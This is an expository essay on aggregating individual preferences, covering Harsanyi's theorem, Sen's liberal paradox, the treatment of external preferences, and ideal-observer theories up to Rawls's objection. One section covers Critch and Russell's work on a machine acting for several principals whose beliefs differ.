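The collective ranking orders options by a weighted sum of utilities, so it can't go in a circle, even if one person's utility is always the negative of another's. If the first person has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, the collective ranking matches the first person's. If their weights are equal, every option ties. Condorcet's three voters also get a consistent ranking. Suppose each gives a first choice 1 and a last choice 0, and their middle options, B, C and A, get 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. With equal weights, B gets 1.9, A gets 1.5 and C gets 1.1. This doesn't contradict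 Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi considered one preference profile at a time and put no conditions on how the weights change between profiles.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem establishes that there are weights but doesn't determine them. Suppose Ann and Ben have to choose between x and y.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 2 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |
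| Ben's utility, multiplied by 3 | 0 | 3 |
| New total | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 changes none of his preferences, even between gambles, but it changes the winner from x to y. As with Chris and Dorothy, somebody has to decide how the two scales compare.

One proposal, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is to let everyone's utility run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. This gives each person an equally long scale, as a vote gives each person an equal say, and x and y tie. But the rule faces Tomasik's objection about the 63rd cookie, and it also violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose we add a third option, z, which Ann ranks halfway between x and y and which has a utility of −9 on Ben's original scale. The difference between x and y now takes up only a tenth of Ben's scale, so x wins by 1.9 to 1, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed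 their mind about x and y.

Another proposal, from the economist Francis Edgeworth, is to use the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as the unit. Ng defends comparisons of this kind in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If x is 20 noticeable steps better than y for Ann, and y is 30 steps better than x for Ben, y wins. This gives definite answers, at least in principle, but it assumes that only pleasure matters and that a barely noticeable step is worth the same to everyone. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, it also means that a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income. Measuring hormones or the firing of neurons would avoid asking people what they notice, but the same physical change may not do everyone the same amount of good.

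We could also ask how many people would have to get a small benefit to match one person getting a large one. Health economists use this method, but it can't justify adding up well-being, because it assumes that well-being adds up across people.

We can sometimes set the weights on people's utilities by comparing how well off people are, without measuring by how much. Suppose Ann with x is exactly as well off as Ben with y, and Ann with y is exactly as well off as Ben with x. Then x and y differ only in who gets the better position, so an impartial judge should rank them equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if this principle holds generally, everyone's utility goes on one common scale with equal weights. But we can't get the comparisons it needs from people's preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016) explain in *Aggregating extended preferences* that one person's preferences rank her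 own situations and another's rank his, so comparing the two rankings doesn't tell us which of them is better off.

Each of these proposals therefore brings in something besides preferences, either a view about pleasure or one about fairness. Critics call the choice between them arbitrary, and they are right that preferences alone can't settle it. But Harsanyi had a good reply: refusing to compare people doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone whose choices for a group meet his premises acts as if she had compared its members, whether or not she thinks such comparisons make sense. In 1955 he accepted that different judges would use different weights. Later he rescaled people's utilities so that the weights came out equal. Mongin and Pivato (2018) regret this rescaling in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, because nothing in the theorem justifies it.

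### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism a justification it had lacked. Bentham had said to add up the good an act does each person, but he never explained why. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure how well a person's life goes.

Their point is easiest to see with two people who differ only in how they feel about risk. Suppose a good, a middling and a bad life would each be worth the same to Ann as to Ben. Ann finds the middling life as good as a gamble with equal chances of the good life and the bad one. Ben is more cautious, and finds it as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the good life and a 20% chance of the bad one. If each person's scale runs from 0 for the bad life to 1 for the good life, the middling life is worth 0.5 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben. If we can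 lift only one of them from a bad life to a middling one, the sum favours Ben, just because he dislikes gambling.

Even if everyone has the same attitude to risk, adding utilities may rank outcomes differently from adding well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being, so that she prefers a moderate amount for certain to an even chance of double that amount or nothing. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total as one with 10 and another with 0. But the square roots add up to about 4.5 for the equal division and 3.2 for the unequal one, so adding utilities favours the equal division. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because it gives priority to people who are worse off. Harsanyi's theorem therefore ties a group's attitude to inequality to its members' attitude to risk, and it supports utilitarianism only if people should be neutral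 about risks to their well-being.

Sen explained, through an imaginary dialogue, that his numbers for well-being came from introspection and need not match anyone's preferences between gambles. Harsanyi later objected that Sen would follow the same formula as a utilitarian while refusing to call it utilitarian, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not pick out one exact quantity, so Harsanyi had no established measure to get wrong, and gambles offer one reasonable way to define one. Similarly, we can't say whether one box is twice the size of another until we decide whether "size" means length or volume.

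Mongin and Pivato take a position in between. Sen showed that these utilities might not measure well-being, but showing that they don't would take a further argument. Greaves's defence works best if we have no firm views about how much people gain. Ann and Ben's case is harder for her because it seems clear that the two would gain equally. The dispute is about whether the collective ranking has anything to do with how well people's lives go, and it doesn't affect whether that ranking is consistent.

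### Fair chances and equal outcomes

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that a group's ranking of gambles must meet the same conditions as a person's. Suppose Ann and Ben both want something that only one of them can have, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other.

| | Heads: Ann, Ben | Tails: Ann, Ben | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
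| Toss a coin for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal, so adding utilities makes the group indifferent. Diamond thought the group should toss the coin, because that gives Ben a fair chance. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't allow this, because if giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben are equally good, any gamble between the two must be as good as either. The economist Mark Machina gives the example of a mother who has one present and two children and would rather draw lots than choose, a preference most people would find reasonable.

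Harsanyi answered that a group should be at least as rational as a person. Sen pointed out that this begs the question, since Diamond's example gives a reason to doubt that a rational group must meet these conditions. Harsanyi also argued that Ann and Ben had already had equal chances in the "great lottery of life", which could have made either of them the other, so another lottery would add nothing, though Ben could fairly object that he never knowingly took part in that earlier lottery.

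A more promising defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different from watching someone hand the present to your sister, and if Ben minds the second more, the coin toss has a higher total. This saves the theorem, but if we may add any complaint about a procedure to the description of its outcome, the premises hardly rule anything out.

Other egalitarians care less about fair chances than about how equal people end up. They have to give up the Pareto condition instead, as one of Mongin and Pivato's examples shows. One policy uses a coin toss to decide which of two people gets 81 units of utility and which gets 9. Another uses a coin toss to decide who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person's expected utility is 45 under the first policy and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. Suppose the group adds the square roots of people's utilities, to favour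 whoever is worse off. Whichever way the coin lands, the first policy scores 9 + 3 = 12 and the second 8 + 5 = 13, so the group chooses the second even though both people prefer the first. An egalitarian can defend this choice because we know in advance that the first policy will leave somebody with only 9, even though nobody knows who.

### When people disagree about the facts

In all these examples, everyone agrees how likely each outcome is, as the theorem requires. An example from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, by the economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, shows what can go wrong when people disagree about the odds. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. If they fight, one will win and the other will die.

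Suppose each duellist values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 90% sure he will win. Each then gives the duel an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which is better than 0, so both want to fight. By the Pareto condition, the group should rank the duel above calling it off.

But the duel looks bad on any single estimate of who will win. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, so with equal weights the total is −4. Unequal weights don't remove the problem. At these stakes, a man should fight only if his chance of winning is more than five in six. Two men can't both have such a chance in the same duel, so they agree to fight only because at least one of them is wrong about his chances.

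The economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the difficulty is general. He used the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, in which a person's preferences reveal both her probabilities and her utilities, as bets on a horse race do. Suppose that two people's preferences and the collective ranking all fit Savage's theory, that the Pareto condition holds, and that the two people agree about at least one pair of options. If their utilities differ by more than a choice of scale, they must assign exactly the same probabilities to everything. People never do, so the premises can't all hold when utilities differ in this way.

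The duel shows why. To respect what both men want, the group has to judge the duel by each man's own beliefs. Each man's utility then counts for 0.9 in the case where he wins and 0.1 in the case where he dies, so the group gives the winner nine times as much weight as the loser, whoever wins. A group with one set of beliefs and one set of values can't do this, because it must give each man's utility the same weight whoever wins. Mongin and Pivato report that conditions much weaker than Savage's lead to the same result. One of these conditions is that an option is better than another if it turns out better in every possible case.

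Most replies therefore restrict the Pareto condition. A group should defer to its members about what they want, but they can be mistaken about the facts, and the group has less reason to respect an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs. Mongin calls such an agreement "spurious unanimity". Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the condition only to choices that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The group's utilities are then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. In the duel, the average gives each man an even chance of dying, so the group calls it off.

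This restriction still allows some bad agreements, as a game adapted from another of Mongin and Pivato's examples shows. A prize that Ann and Ben will share is in one of three boxes. Both initially think it has a 49% chance of being in the first, 2% in the second and 49% in the third. They may open either the two outer boxes or the middle one. Ann secretly looks into the third box and Ben into the first, and both find nothing. Each is now 96% sure that the prize is in an outer box, so they agree on the probability that matters and both want to open the outer boxes. But together they have ruled out both of those, so the prize must be in the middle. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew their beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition could work out what each had seen, and so would have no excuse for following their advice.

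Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, instead propose respecting a unanimous preference only if there is some set of beliefs that would give everyone a reason for that preference if they all held it. No such beliefs exist for the duel, but Ann and Ben's original beliefs meet the condition for the boxes, so this test doesn't catch that mistake either. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* offers a third version, which counts unanimity only under beliefs that society considers reasonable. That seems closer to what we want, but someone then has to decide which beliefs are reasonable.

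In *The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty*, Berens and Chochua imagine a judge who adopts each person's beliefs and preferences together and adds up the results, without merging the beliefs. This avoids Mongin's theorem, but the judge would let the duellists fight, since each prefers the duel given his own beliefs.

### Weights that shift over time

The AI researcher Andrew Critch also lets each person keep their own beliefs, and asks what follows for a machine that several people build to act for them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Ann and Ben. Each of them values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red, and Ben is 90% sure it will be green.

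If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If they instead tell it to give Ann the whole cake when it is red and Ben the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. If one person has more than two thirds of the weight, the robot gives that person the whole cake whatever its colour. Otherwise, it can always do at least as well by splitting the cake.

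Critch proved that a policy must use changing weights if no alternative is to be better for one person without being worse for another, by their own estimates. The machine starts with a weight for each person and multiplies it by the probability that person's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Ben. If a second red cake arrived, and each of them had judged it as likely as the first and independent of it, the ratio would rise to 81 to 1. When people share the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

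So a person who predicts badly loses influence over everything the machine does, including matters unrelated to the prediction. This follows from what both people wanted at the start, but it may be hard to accept later, and Ben might well try to switch the machine off. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) mentions several other limits. The proof assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ben has seen something that Ann hasn't, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him. People may also lie about their beliefs to get a better deal. And a machine that ignores Ben completely also meets Critch's condition, so Ann and Ben still have to bargain over their starting weights.

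The cake bet would fail the test that rules out the duel, because no shared belief could make both Ann and Ben want it. Ann gains only if the chance of red is more than two thirds, and Ben gains only if the chance of green is more than two thirds. The bet also reduces the total from 40 to 30 whatever the colour. A judge who cares how things turn out would therefore split the cake. Critch allows the bet because Ann and Ben have to agree before there is a shared machine. If the terms look worse to them than having a machine each, they may build two that compete.

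## Desires about how other people live

If people cared only about their own meals, clothes and reading, a town of a thousand could satisfy everyone's wishes at once. If each resident also has a wish about how every other resident should live, that adds 999,000 wishes, and two people who disagree about what a third should eat can't both get their way. Dorothy's wish that nobody build domino towers is a desire of this kind, as are many religious convictions and much ordinary affection.

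Letting each person decide about their own life, whatever the neighbours think, is a natural response, but Sen showed that even a very small amount of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto condition.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen imagined a prude and a libertine, usually called Prude and Lewd, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude with it even more.

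| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man controls his own reading. "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in whether Prude reads it, so his preference decides, and "nobody reads it" ranks higher. In the same way, "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it" because Lewd prefers it. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto condition ranks "Prude reads it" higher. The ranking therefore goes in a circle, with "Prude" above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude".

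Sen proved that no rule covering every possible profile can always avoid such circles if it meets the Pareto condition and gives at least two people control over one pair of options each. His proof does not assume Arrow's independence condition, so dropping that condition does not solve the problem. The Borda rule, for example, gives "Prude" 3 points, "nobody" 2 and "Lewd" 1. That ranking is consistent, but it goes against both men's preferences about their own reading.

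Comparing how strongly people feel doesn't help either. Sen (1999) argues that a person can have a claim to decide what he reads even if other people care about it more than he does. A weighted sum of utilities avoids a circular ranking only because it doesn't let anyone settle any choice alone.

Each man's use of his right badly hurts the other. When Prude declines to read the book, Lewd gets his last choice instead of his first, and when Lewd reads it rather than leaving it unread, the same happens to Prude. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, argue that this is typical. In a circle like this one, each person who exercises a right is also badly hurt by someone else's, meaning that she ranks the two options at stake in the opposite order, with at least one other option between them. They suggest that a right should lapse when it would hurt someone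 in this way, and compare this to noise laws that officials enforce only if somebody complains. Here both men would lose their rights, which removes the circle. But Lewd's freedom to read would then depend on how much his reading shocked Prude, and the right was meant to protect him from exactly that dependence.

### Trading and waiving rights

Perhaps Prude and Lewd should agree that Prude alone will read the book, as they do in a version of the story quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009). If Prude agrees freely, it is hard to see what is illiberal about the result.

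But each man would like to break the agreement. If each has a copy, Prude would rather not read his and Lewd would rather read his, whatever the other does. So Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. As Saari and Petron note, the economist Ben Fine recognised this in 1975 as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. If the two men face many such choices and care enough about the future, each can keep his side of the bargain as long as the other does. With a single copy, somebody would have to check that Prude was reading it and Lewd wasn't, and people who value private reading are unlikely to welcome that.

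Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should keep their rights but sometimes waive them. *Collective Rationality* (Karni, 1976) says that a person waives her right to choose one option over another if using it could lead, through other people's rights or unanimous agreement, to something she likes no better than the option she turned down. If Prude insists on "nobody" over "Prude", Lewd can use his right to get "Lewd", which Prude likes even less than reading the book himself. Prude therefore waives his right. Lewd has no reason to waive his, so the ranking is "Prude", "Lewd", "nobody", and Prude reads the book.

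This always produces a choice, but the choices don't follow a single consistent ranking. Prude reads the book when Lewd could otherwise read it, but if Lewd loses his glasses and can't read, Prude no longer has a reason to waive his right, and nobody reads it. That seems reasonable as a description of bargaining, but it means that removing an option nobody would have chosen can change the result.

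Karni also uses an example of Gibbard's to show that people can gain by lying. Edwin most wants to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin and least wants to marry the judge, who is willing to marry her. If both are honest, Edwin uses his right to refuse and they stay single. If Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin waives his right and marries her. But he can answer her bluff by pretending that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her. He then keeps his right to refuse, and Angelina has to marry the judge unless she admits the truth. Karni doubts that a result that depends on threats and cheating can be called just.

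### Rights as limits, and unanimity as something less than final

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that Sen had misdescribed rights. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), he argued that rights remove some options before the group chooses, rather than ranking them. If he has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, the group should not rank the options in which he lives in New York. In Sen's example, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, so the group has nothing left to decide. The collective ranking can still put "Prude" above "Lewd", as both men do, but it doesn't determine who reads the book.

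Another example of Gibbard's makes this view more attractive. Suppose Ann wants her shirt to be a different colour from Ben's, while Ben wants his to match hers. If both wear red, Ann would rather wear blue. If she switches, Ben would rather wear blue too. Ann would then rather go back to red, and so would Ben once she did. If the collective ranking must follow each person's preference whenever only their own shirt changes, the ranking is circular even without the Pareto condition. On Nozick's view this difficulty doesn't arise, because Ann and Ben may each wear what they like and neither has a right to a particular combination. According to Suzumura, Nozick's remark gave rise to a family of theories that describe rights as the moves a person may make in a game.

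*Paradoxul libertarian în cadrul informațional nozickian* (Ungureanu, 2009) reports Sen's 1976 reply that a ranking meant to take everything into account must include people's ability to exercise their rights. Sen later added that liberty consists of both being in charge of one's own choices and getting what one would choose in one's own life. Nozick's account protects only the first. It also leaves the original conflict in place, because Lewd ends up with the book although both men would prefer Prude to have it.

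Sen's own solution lets liberty and unanimity limit each other. A unanimous preference normally counts, but it may count for less when it depends on people's wishes about somebody else's private life. Sen thinks the limits should depend partly on the trade-offs people themselves endorse. For example, Lewd might want Prude to read the book but think this wish shouldn't affect what Prude does. If the group leaves out Lewd's wish, there is no longer a unanimous preference for "Prude" over "Lewd", and the men's rights produce the consistent ranking Lewd, nobody, Prude. This works well if at least one of them is tolerant. If neither is, somebody else has to decide whether liberty or unanimity matters more.

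### Leaving some preferences out

A more drastic approach is to leave some preferences out before combining the rest. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He wanted to ignore the external ones. In the case of the book, that would leave only Prude's preference not to read it and Lewd's preference to read it, so the ranking would again be Lewd, nobody, Prude.

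Dworkin's reason was that external preferences lead to double counting. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the last dose of a medicine, and three neighbours want Ann to have it because they dislike Ben's family. If everyone's preference counts, Ann wins by four to one. But each neighbour has only one preference, and it is counted once. The better objection, which many people share, is that equal respect requires that Ben's chance of treatment not depend on how popular he is.

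Kind preferences raise the same problem. Tomasik notes that if everyone cared about everyone else, helping a person would do good mainly by pleasing all the others. He finds this strange but suspects it seems so only because most people care largely about themselves.

Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, which removes antisocial preferences such as malice and envy and keeps the friendly ones. This changes what his theorem can justify, because the Pareto condition then applies to what people would want without their hostile desires rather than to what they actually want.

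The theory of well-being offers another way to draw the line. On one popular account, something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) discusses a difficulty with this account that Derek Parfit illustrated with a stranger on a train. You talk to the stranger, come to hope that she recovers from her illness, and never hear of her again. If she does recover, it is hard to believe that her recovery makes your own life better. Mark Overvold suggested counting only desires for things that logically couldn't happen unless you existed at the time. But this test still counts your desire to do your duty, even if doing it ruins you.

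Barrett's solution is to count only what a person desires for her own sake. He takes whose sake a desire is for to be a basic feature of it, like its strength. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and these are different desires for the same event. This is a theory of what is good for someone, and it becomes a way of filtering preferences only if we add that a group should care only about its members' well-being.

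Here is how the three tests treat some common desires.

| Desire | Personal preferences only | No antisocial preferences | Only what people want for their own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice: that a rival be ruined | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on the motive |
| Envy: that a neighbour lose a house finer than one's own | Excluded | Excluded | Usually counted |
| Religious duty: to keep a fast oneself | Counted | Counted | Excluded if done only for God's sake |
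| Religious duty: that others keep the fast | Excluded | Counted if well meant | Usually excluded |
| Concern: that a sister stop suffering | Excluded | Counted | Excluded if felt only for her sake |

The last column gives the oddest results. An envious man's desire to see his neighbour brought down counts, because he usually wants it for his own sake, while a loving brother's concern for his sister doesn't. A defender can reply that ignoring the brother does his sister no harm, because her own wish to stop suffering still counts. This reply is good if she can make her wishes known, but less convincing if she is a baby or unconscious and only her brother speaks for her.

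Religious duty is the hardest case for Harsanyi's test. Prude may sincerely believe that the book endangers Lewd's soul and want to protect him, just as the brother wants to protect his sister. Lewd may think that a passionate novel would do Prude good. Neither preference is malicious, so the test keeps both, and Sen's circle returns. To exclude them, we would have to decide that Prude and Lewd are mistaken about what is good for each other, or that even well-meant interference shouldn't count.

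Dworkin's test removes the circle, but it can exclude preferences that seem to matter. Suppose some people enjoy bullfights and others want to stop them because of the bulls. The test counts the spectators' personal preferences but excludes the protesters' external ones, so the bullfights go ahead however many people object, unless the bulls' own preferences count. The test also depends on how people describe what they want. Dorothy's preference is external, but she might make it sound personal by saying that she wants to live in a world without towers.

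Even a perfect filter would leave many conflicts in place. The three people dividing 100 coins have no desires about each other's lives, and majority voting still produces a cycle. Filtering removes conflicts caused by interference, malice or moral disapproval, which is often a real gain. But we can't use people's preferences to decide which ones to exclude. Prude and Lewd would each exclude the other's, so whoever applies the filter needs a moral view of their own.

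### The person who wants whatever the group rejects

Some people seem to make agreement impossible on purpose. Suppose Carl always wants the opposite of what Ann wants. The group then has no unanimous preferences, but a rule that weighs preferences can still easily rank the options. If Carl's preferences are as strong as Ann's and count equally, the two cancel out and everyone else's preferences determine the ranking.

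This works because Ann's ranking is fixed, which gives Carl a fixed ranking too. If Ann wanted whatever Carl wanted, neither of them could settle on a preference, just as Ann and Ben couldn't settle on their shirts.

Vera's preference is harder to handle because she wants whatever the group rejects. Suppose Ann votes for tea, Ben votes for coffee, and Vera has the deciding vote. If the group is going to choose tea, Vera wants coffee, and her vote makes coffee win. The reverse happens if the group is going to choose coffee, so neither choice is stable, however much or little Vera cares.

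The problem arises only when Vera can change the result. If Ann, Ben and a third person all vote for tea, tea wins whatever Vera does, and she is merely disappointed. A coin toss can help. If Vera always favours whichever drink is less likely, she favours neither when the chances are equal, so the group can settle on a fair toss. But she will want the other drink once the coin has landed.

An aggregation rule needs each person's ranking of the options, but Vera doesn't have one until the rule has produced a result. The group could reasonably treat her as indifferent between tea and coffee, since she will object equally to either choice and neither can give her what she wants. Ann and Ben's votes then tie, and they can break the tie however they like without Vera's reaction changing the result.

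## The impartial spectator and the objection that persons are separate

Anyone combining people's preferences must decide some things the preferences don't determine, such as how much each person's gain should count and which desires to leave out. One old proposal is to ask what an onlooker with no stake in the matter would decide.

### The spectator from Hume to Firth

David Hume thought that our moral judgments come from sympathy, by which he meant our tendency to share other people's feelings. But someone else's pain moves us less when it is far away. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, describes Hume's remedy, which is for everyone to judge from the same general point of view. Otherwise, Hume thought, people would continually contradict each other, since each would judge a person's character by how it looked from his own position.

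Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who puts himself in the place of each person concerned and approves of a feeling if he finds that he shares it. Smith's spectator therefore doesn't have to accept every feeling at full strength. He might try to share Dorothy's horror of domino towers, fail, and conclude that it was out of proportion.

John Stuart Mill wrote that utilitarianism requires a person to weigh his own happiness against other people's like "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". As Campbell notes, Hume and Smith had not described the judge as benevolent, although both expected him to admire benevolence. The philosopher Roderick Firth also left benevolence out when he proposed, in the early 1950s, to analyse moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the facts, can imagine them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal interests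 or passions, but is otherwise human. Firth thought love and compassion make someone a better judge only because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

Critics have asked how we could know what an omniscient observer would approve of. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, much as we can predict a bat's without having echolocation. We can be fairly sure, for example, that the observer would disapprove of torture. The observer's reaction to the towers is harder to predict, because Firth doesn't say what the observer cares about. Rawls (1999, first published 1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, notes that no principle of justice follows from a definition like this. The observer might approve of a society because it protects equal liberty or because it maximises happiness.

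We get a definite answer if we suppose the spectator sympathises perfectly with everyone. He imagines himself in each person's place in turn, feels their pleasures and pains, and lets the pains cancel the pleasures. Rawls explains that the strength of the spectator's approval then matches the net sum of satisfaction, so he favours whatever makes that sum largest.

### Lewis's formula

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed that we assess value to several people as if a single person had all their experiences. To decide about the tower, we would imagine living through Chris's life and then Dorothy's, once with the tower and once without, and ask which pair of lives was better. We would be certain to live both lives, so this differs from asking what we would choose if we might turn out to be either person.

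The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart used similar reasoning against people who think that fairness limits the pursuit of happiness. It is rational for me to accept the pain of a visit to the dentist to prevent a toothache. Smart asked why it isn't just as rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if that is the only way to spare Robinson a pain like the toothache.

Lewis was not a utilitarian. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he thought that we learn what is valuable from experience, but that acting rightly also depends on principles that bind any rational person. He also held that the significance of each moment in a life depends on the others, like that of a note in a piece of music. This makes his formula harder to apply, because Chris's experiences followed by Dorothy's might make a better or worse life than the same experiences in the reverse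 order, and we have no reason to prefer either order. The sympathetic spectator avoids this problem only because he adds up the value of the experiences, so their order makes no difference.

### Wishing people well and wanting what they want

*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) distinguishes two ways a judge can take people's desires into account. A *spectator* stands outside the situation and wishes everyone well, so he wants people to get what they want. A *participant* takes up each person's point of view and adopts that person's preferences. Suppose people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake. The spectator values the satisfaction of their desire, whereas the participant values the survival of the rainforest.

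Österberg prefers the spectator's view and Rabinowicz the participant's. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, gives the example of someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity. She cares about understanding the theory and may be indifferent to having one more satisfied desire, so the spectator values something she doesn't. Rabinowicz also adapts an argument from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If all we wanted was for our desires to be satisfied, we would have no desires to satisfy. Rawls makes a similar point about perfect altruists, who would have nothing to decide if they all voted to do whatever everyone else wanted.

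Which kind of judge we choose often makes no difference to the collective ranking. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) considers the same two ideas as theories of well-being and observes that they may agree completely about how well off each person is.

The two judges are more likely to disagree when desires can change. Suppose a pill would make Dorothy stop minding towers. A spectator who considers only the desires people would have in each outcome could give her the pill and let Chris build, since nobody's desires would then be frustrated. Rabinowicz's participant goes by what people actually want, including what they want for situations in which they would feel differently. If Dorothy wants there to be no towers even if she stops minding them, the pill doesn't satisfy that desire. The participant's approach seems to take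 her desire more seriously, because she wanted a world without towers rather than a change in how she felt about them.

### Whether either judge contradicts himself

When Chris and Dorothy want opposite things, the spectator's wishes are incompatible because he wants each of them to be satisfied. He is like a father who wants each of his two daughters to win the same race. The spectator can still rank the outcomes consistently, either by the strength of the desires or as tied.

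The participant's position is stranger, because he finds the same tower both attractive and repellent. Mixed feelings usually concern different features of a thing, as when a cake is delicious but unhealthy. Chris and Dorothy may be reacting to the same feature, since he likes the tower for being made of dominoes and she hates it for that. If the participant adopts their finished rankings, he contradicts himself, because he prefers the tower to no tower and no tower to the tower. If he adopts only their desires, he feels two opposing pulls without contradicting himself, and he can weigh one against the other as people do when they choose between work and a holiday.

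Van Roojen (1996) raises a difficulty for the participant by suggesting that someone who values whatever other people value may be relying on them as the best judges of what is valuable. Chris and Dorothy would then be making rival claims about whether the tower is good, and if both mean good on the whole, at least one of them is wrong. Weighing the strength of their feelings would be a poor way to find out which. Rabinowicz can avoid this difficulty because he thinks we project values onto the world rather than discover them there, but his defence of the participant then depends on a disputed theory of what values are.

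Van Roojen also doubts that the participant is a utilitarian, and McNaughton and Garrard (1996) agree. The participant could value the survival of the rainforest even in a world where nobody cared about it and it did nobody any good. Van Roojen thinks there might be a way round this. Perhaps a person benefits from getting what she wants because the thing itself becomes part of her good, so a benevolent judge would want it for her sake. But he adds that such a judge should follow whatever desires people would have in each situation. On this version, the pill would remove Dorothy's objection after all.

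McNaughton and Garrard also object to the spectator. They ask why he should still care whether people get rainforests and towers if standing back makes him stop caring about those things himself. They think the concern for satisfied desires really comes from a theory of well-being, according to which a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. This criticism is convincing, because impartiality requires a judge not to favour Chris or Dorothy but doesn't tell him what to value on their behalf.

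### Rawls's objection

Rawls thought that the sympathetic spectator was the most natural route to utilitarianism, and that it contained a mistake. The reasoning he attacks has four steps:

1. A person may rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later, since she wants to satisfy her desires as fully as possible on the whole.
2. A society is just if a perfectly sympathetic and impartial spectator would approve of it.
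3. Such a spectator experiences everyone's desires as his own, and so merges them into one system of desire.
4. He therefore chooses for society as a person chooses for herself, and accepts a loss to one person whenever it brings a larger total gain to others.

Rawls does not object to the first step, and he could accept the second if the spectator were merely impartial and well informed. He objects to merging people's desires and then applying a principle made for one person, and he writes that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." If I go to the dentist, I suffer but also avoid the toothache, whereas Jones gets nothing in return for suffering on Robinson's behalf. Rawls argues that the right principle for governing something depends on what kind of thing it is. A society consists of distinct people with separate aims, so we have no reason to expect a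 principle suited to one person to suit a society.

Smart's example makes such trades look more acceptable than they often are. The toothache is worse than the visit to the dentist, so if Jones and Robinson are otherwise equally well off, even a rule that considers only the worst-off person would spare Robinson. Suppose instead that Jones must suffer 10 units of pain to save a hundred other people 1 unit each. Someone who faced all these pains herself would accept the 10 to avoid the 100, and the spectator would make the same choice for the group. But Jones would end up much worse off than anyone else so that each of the others could gain very little.

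More benevolence wouldn't help, because a judge who loves everyone wants Jones to escape his pain and the others to escape theirs. Rawls says benevolence is "at sea" when the people it loves have conflicting claims. He would have an impartial judge apply the principles people would agree to if nobody knew their own position in society. He thinks they would choose equal basic liberties for all and allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off.

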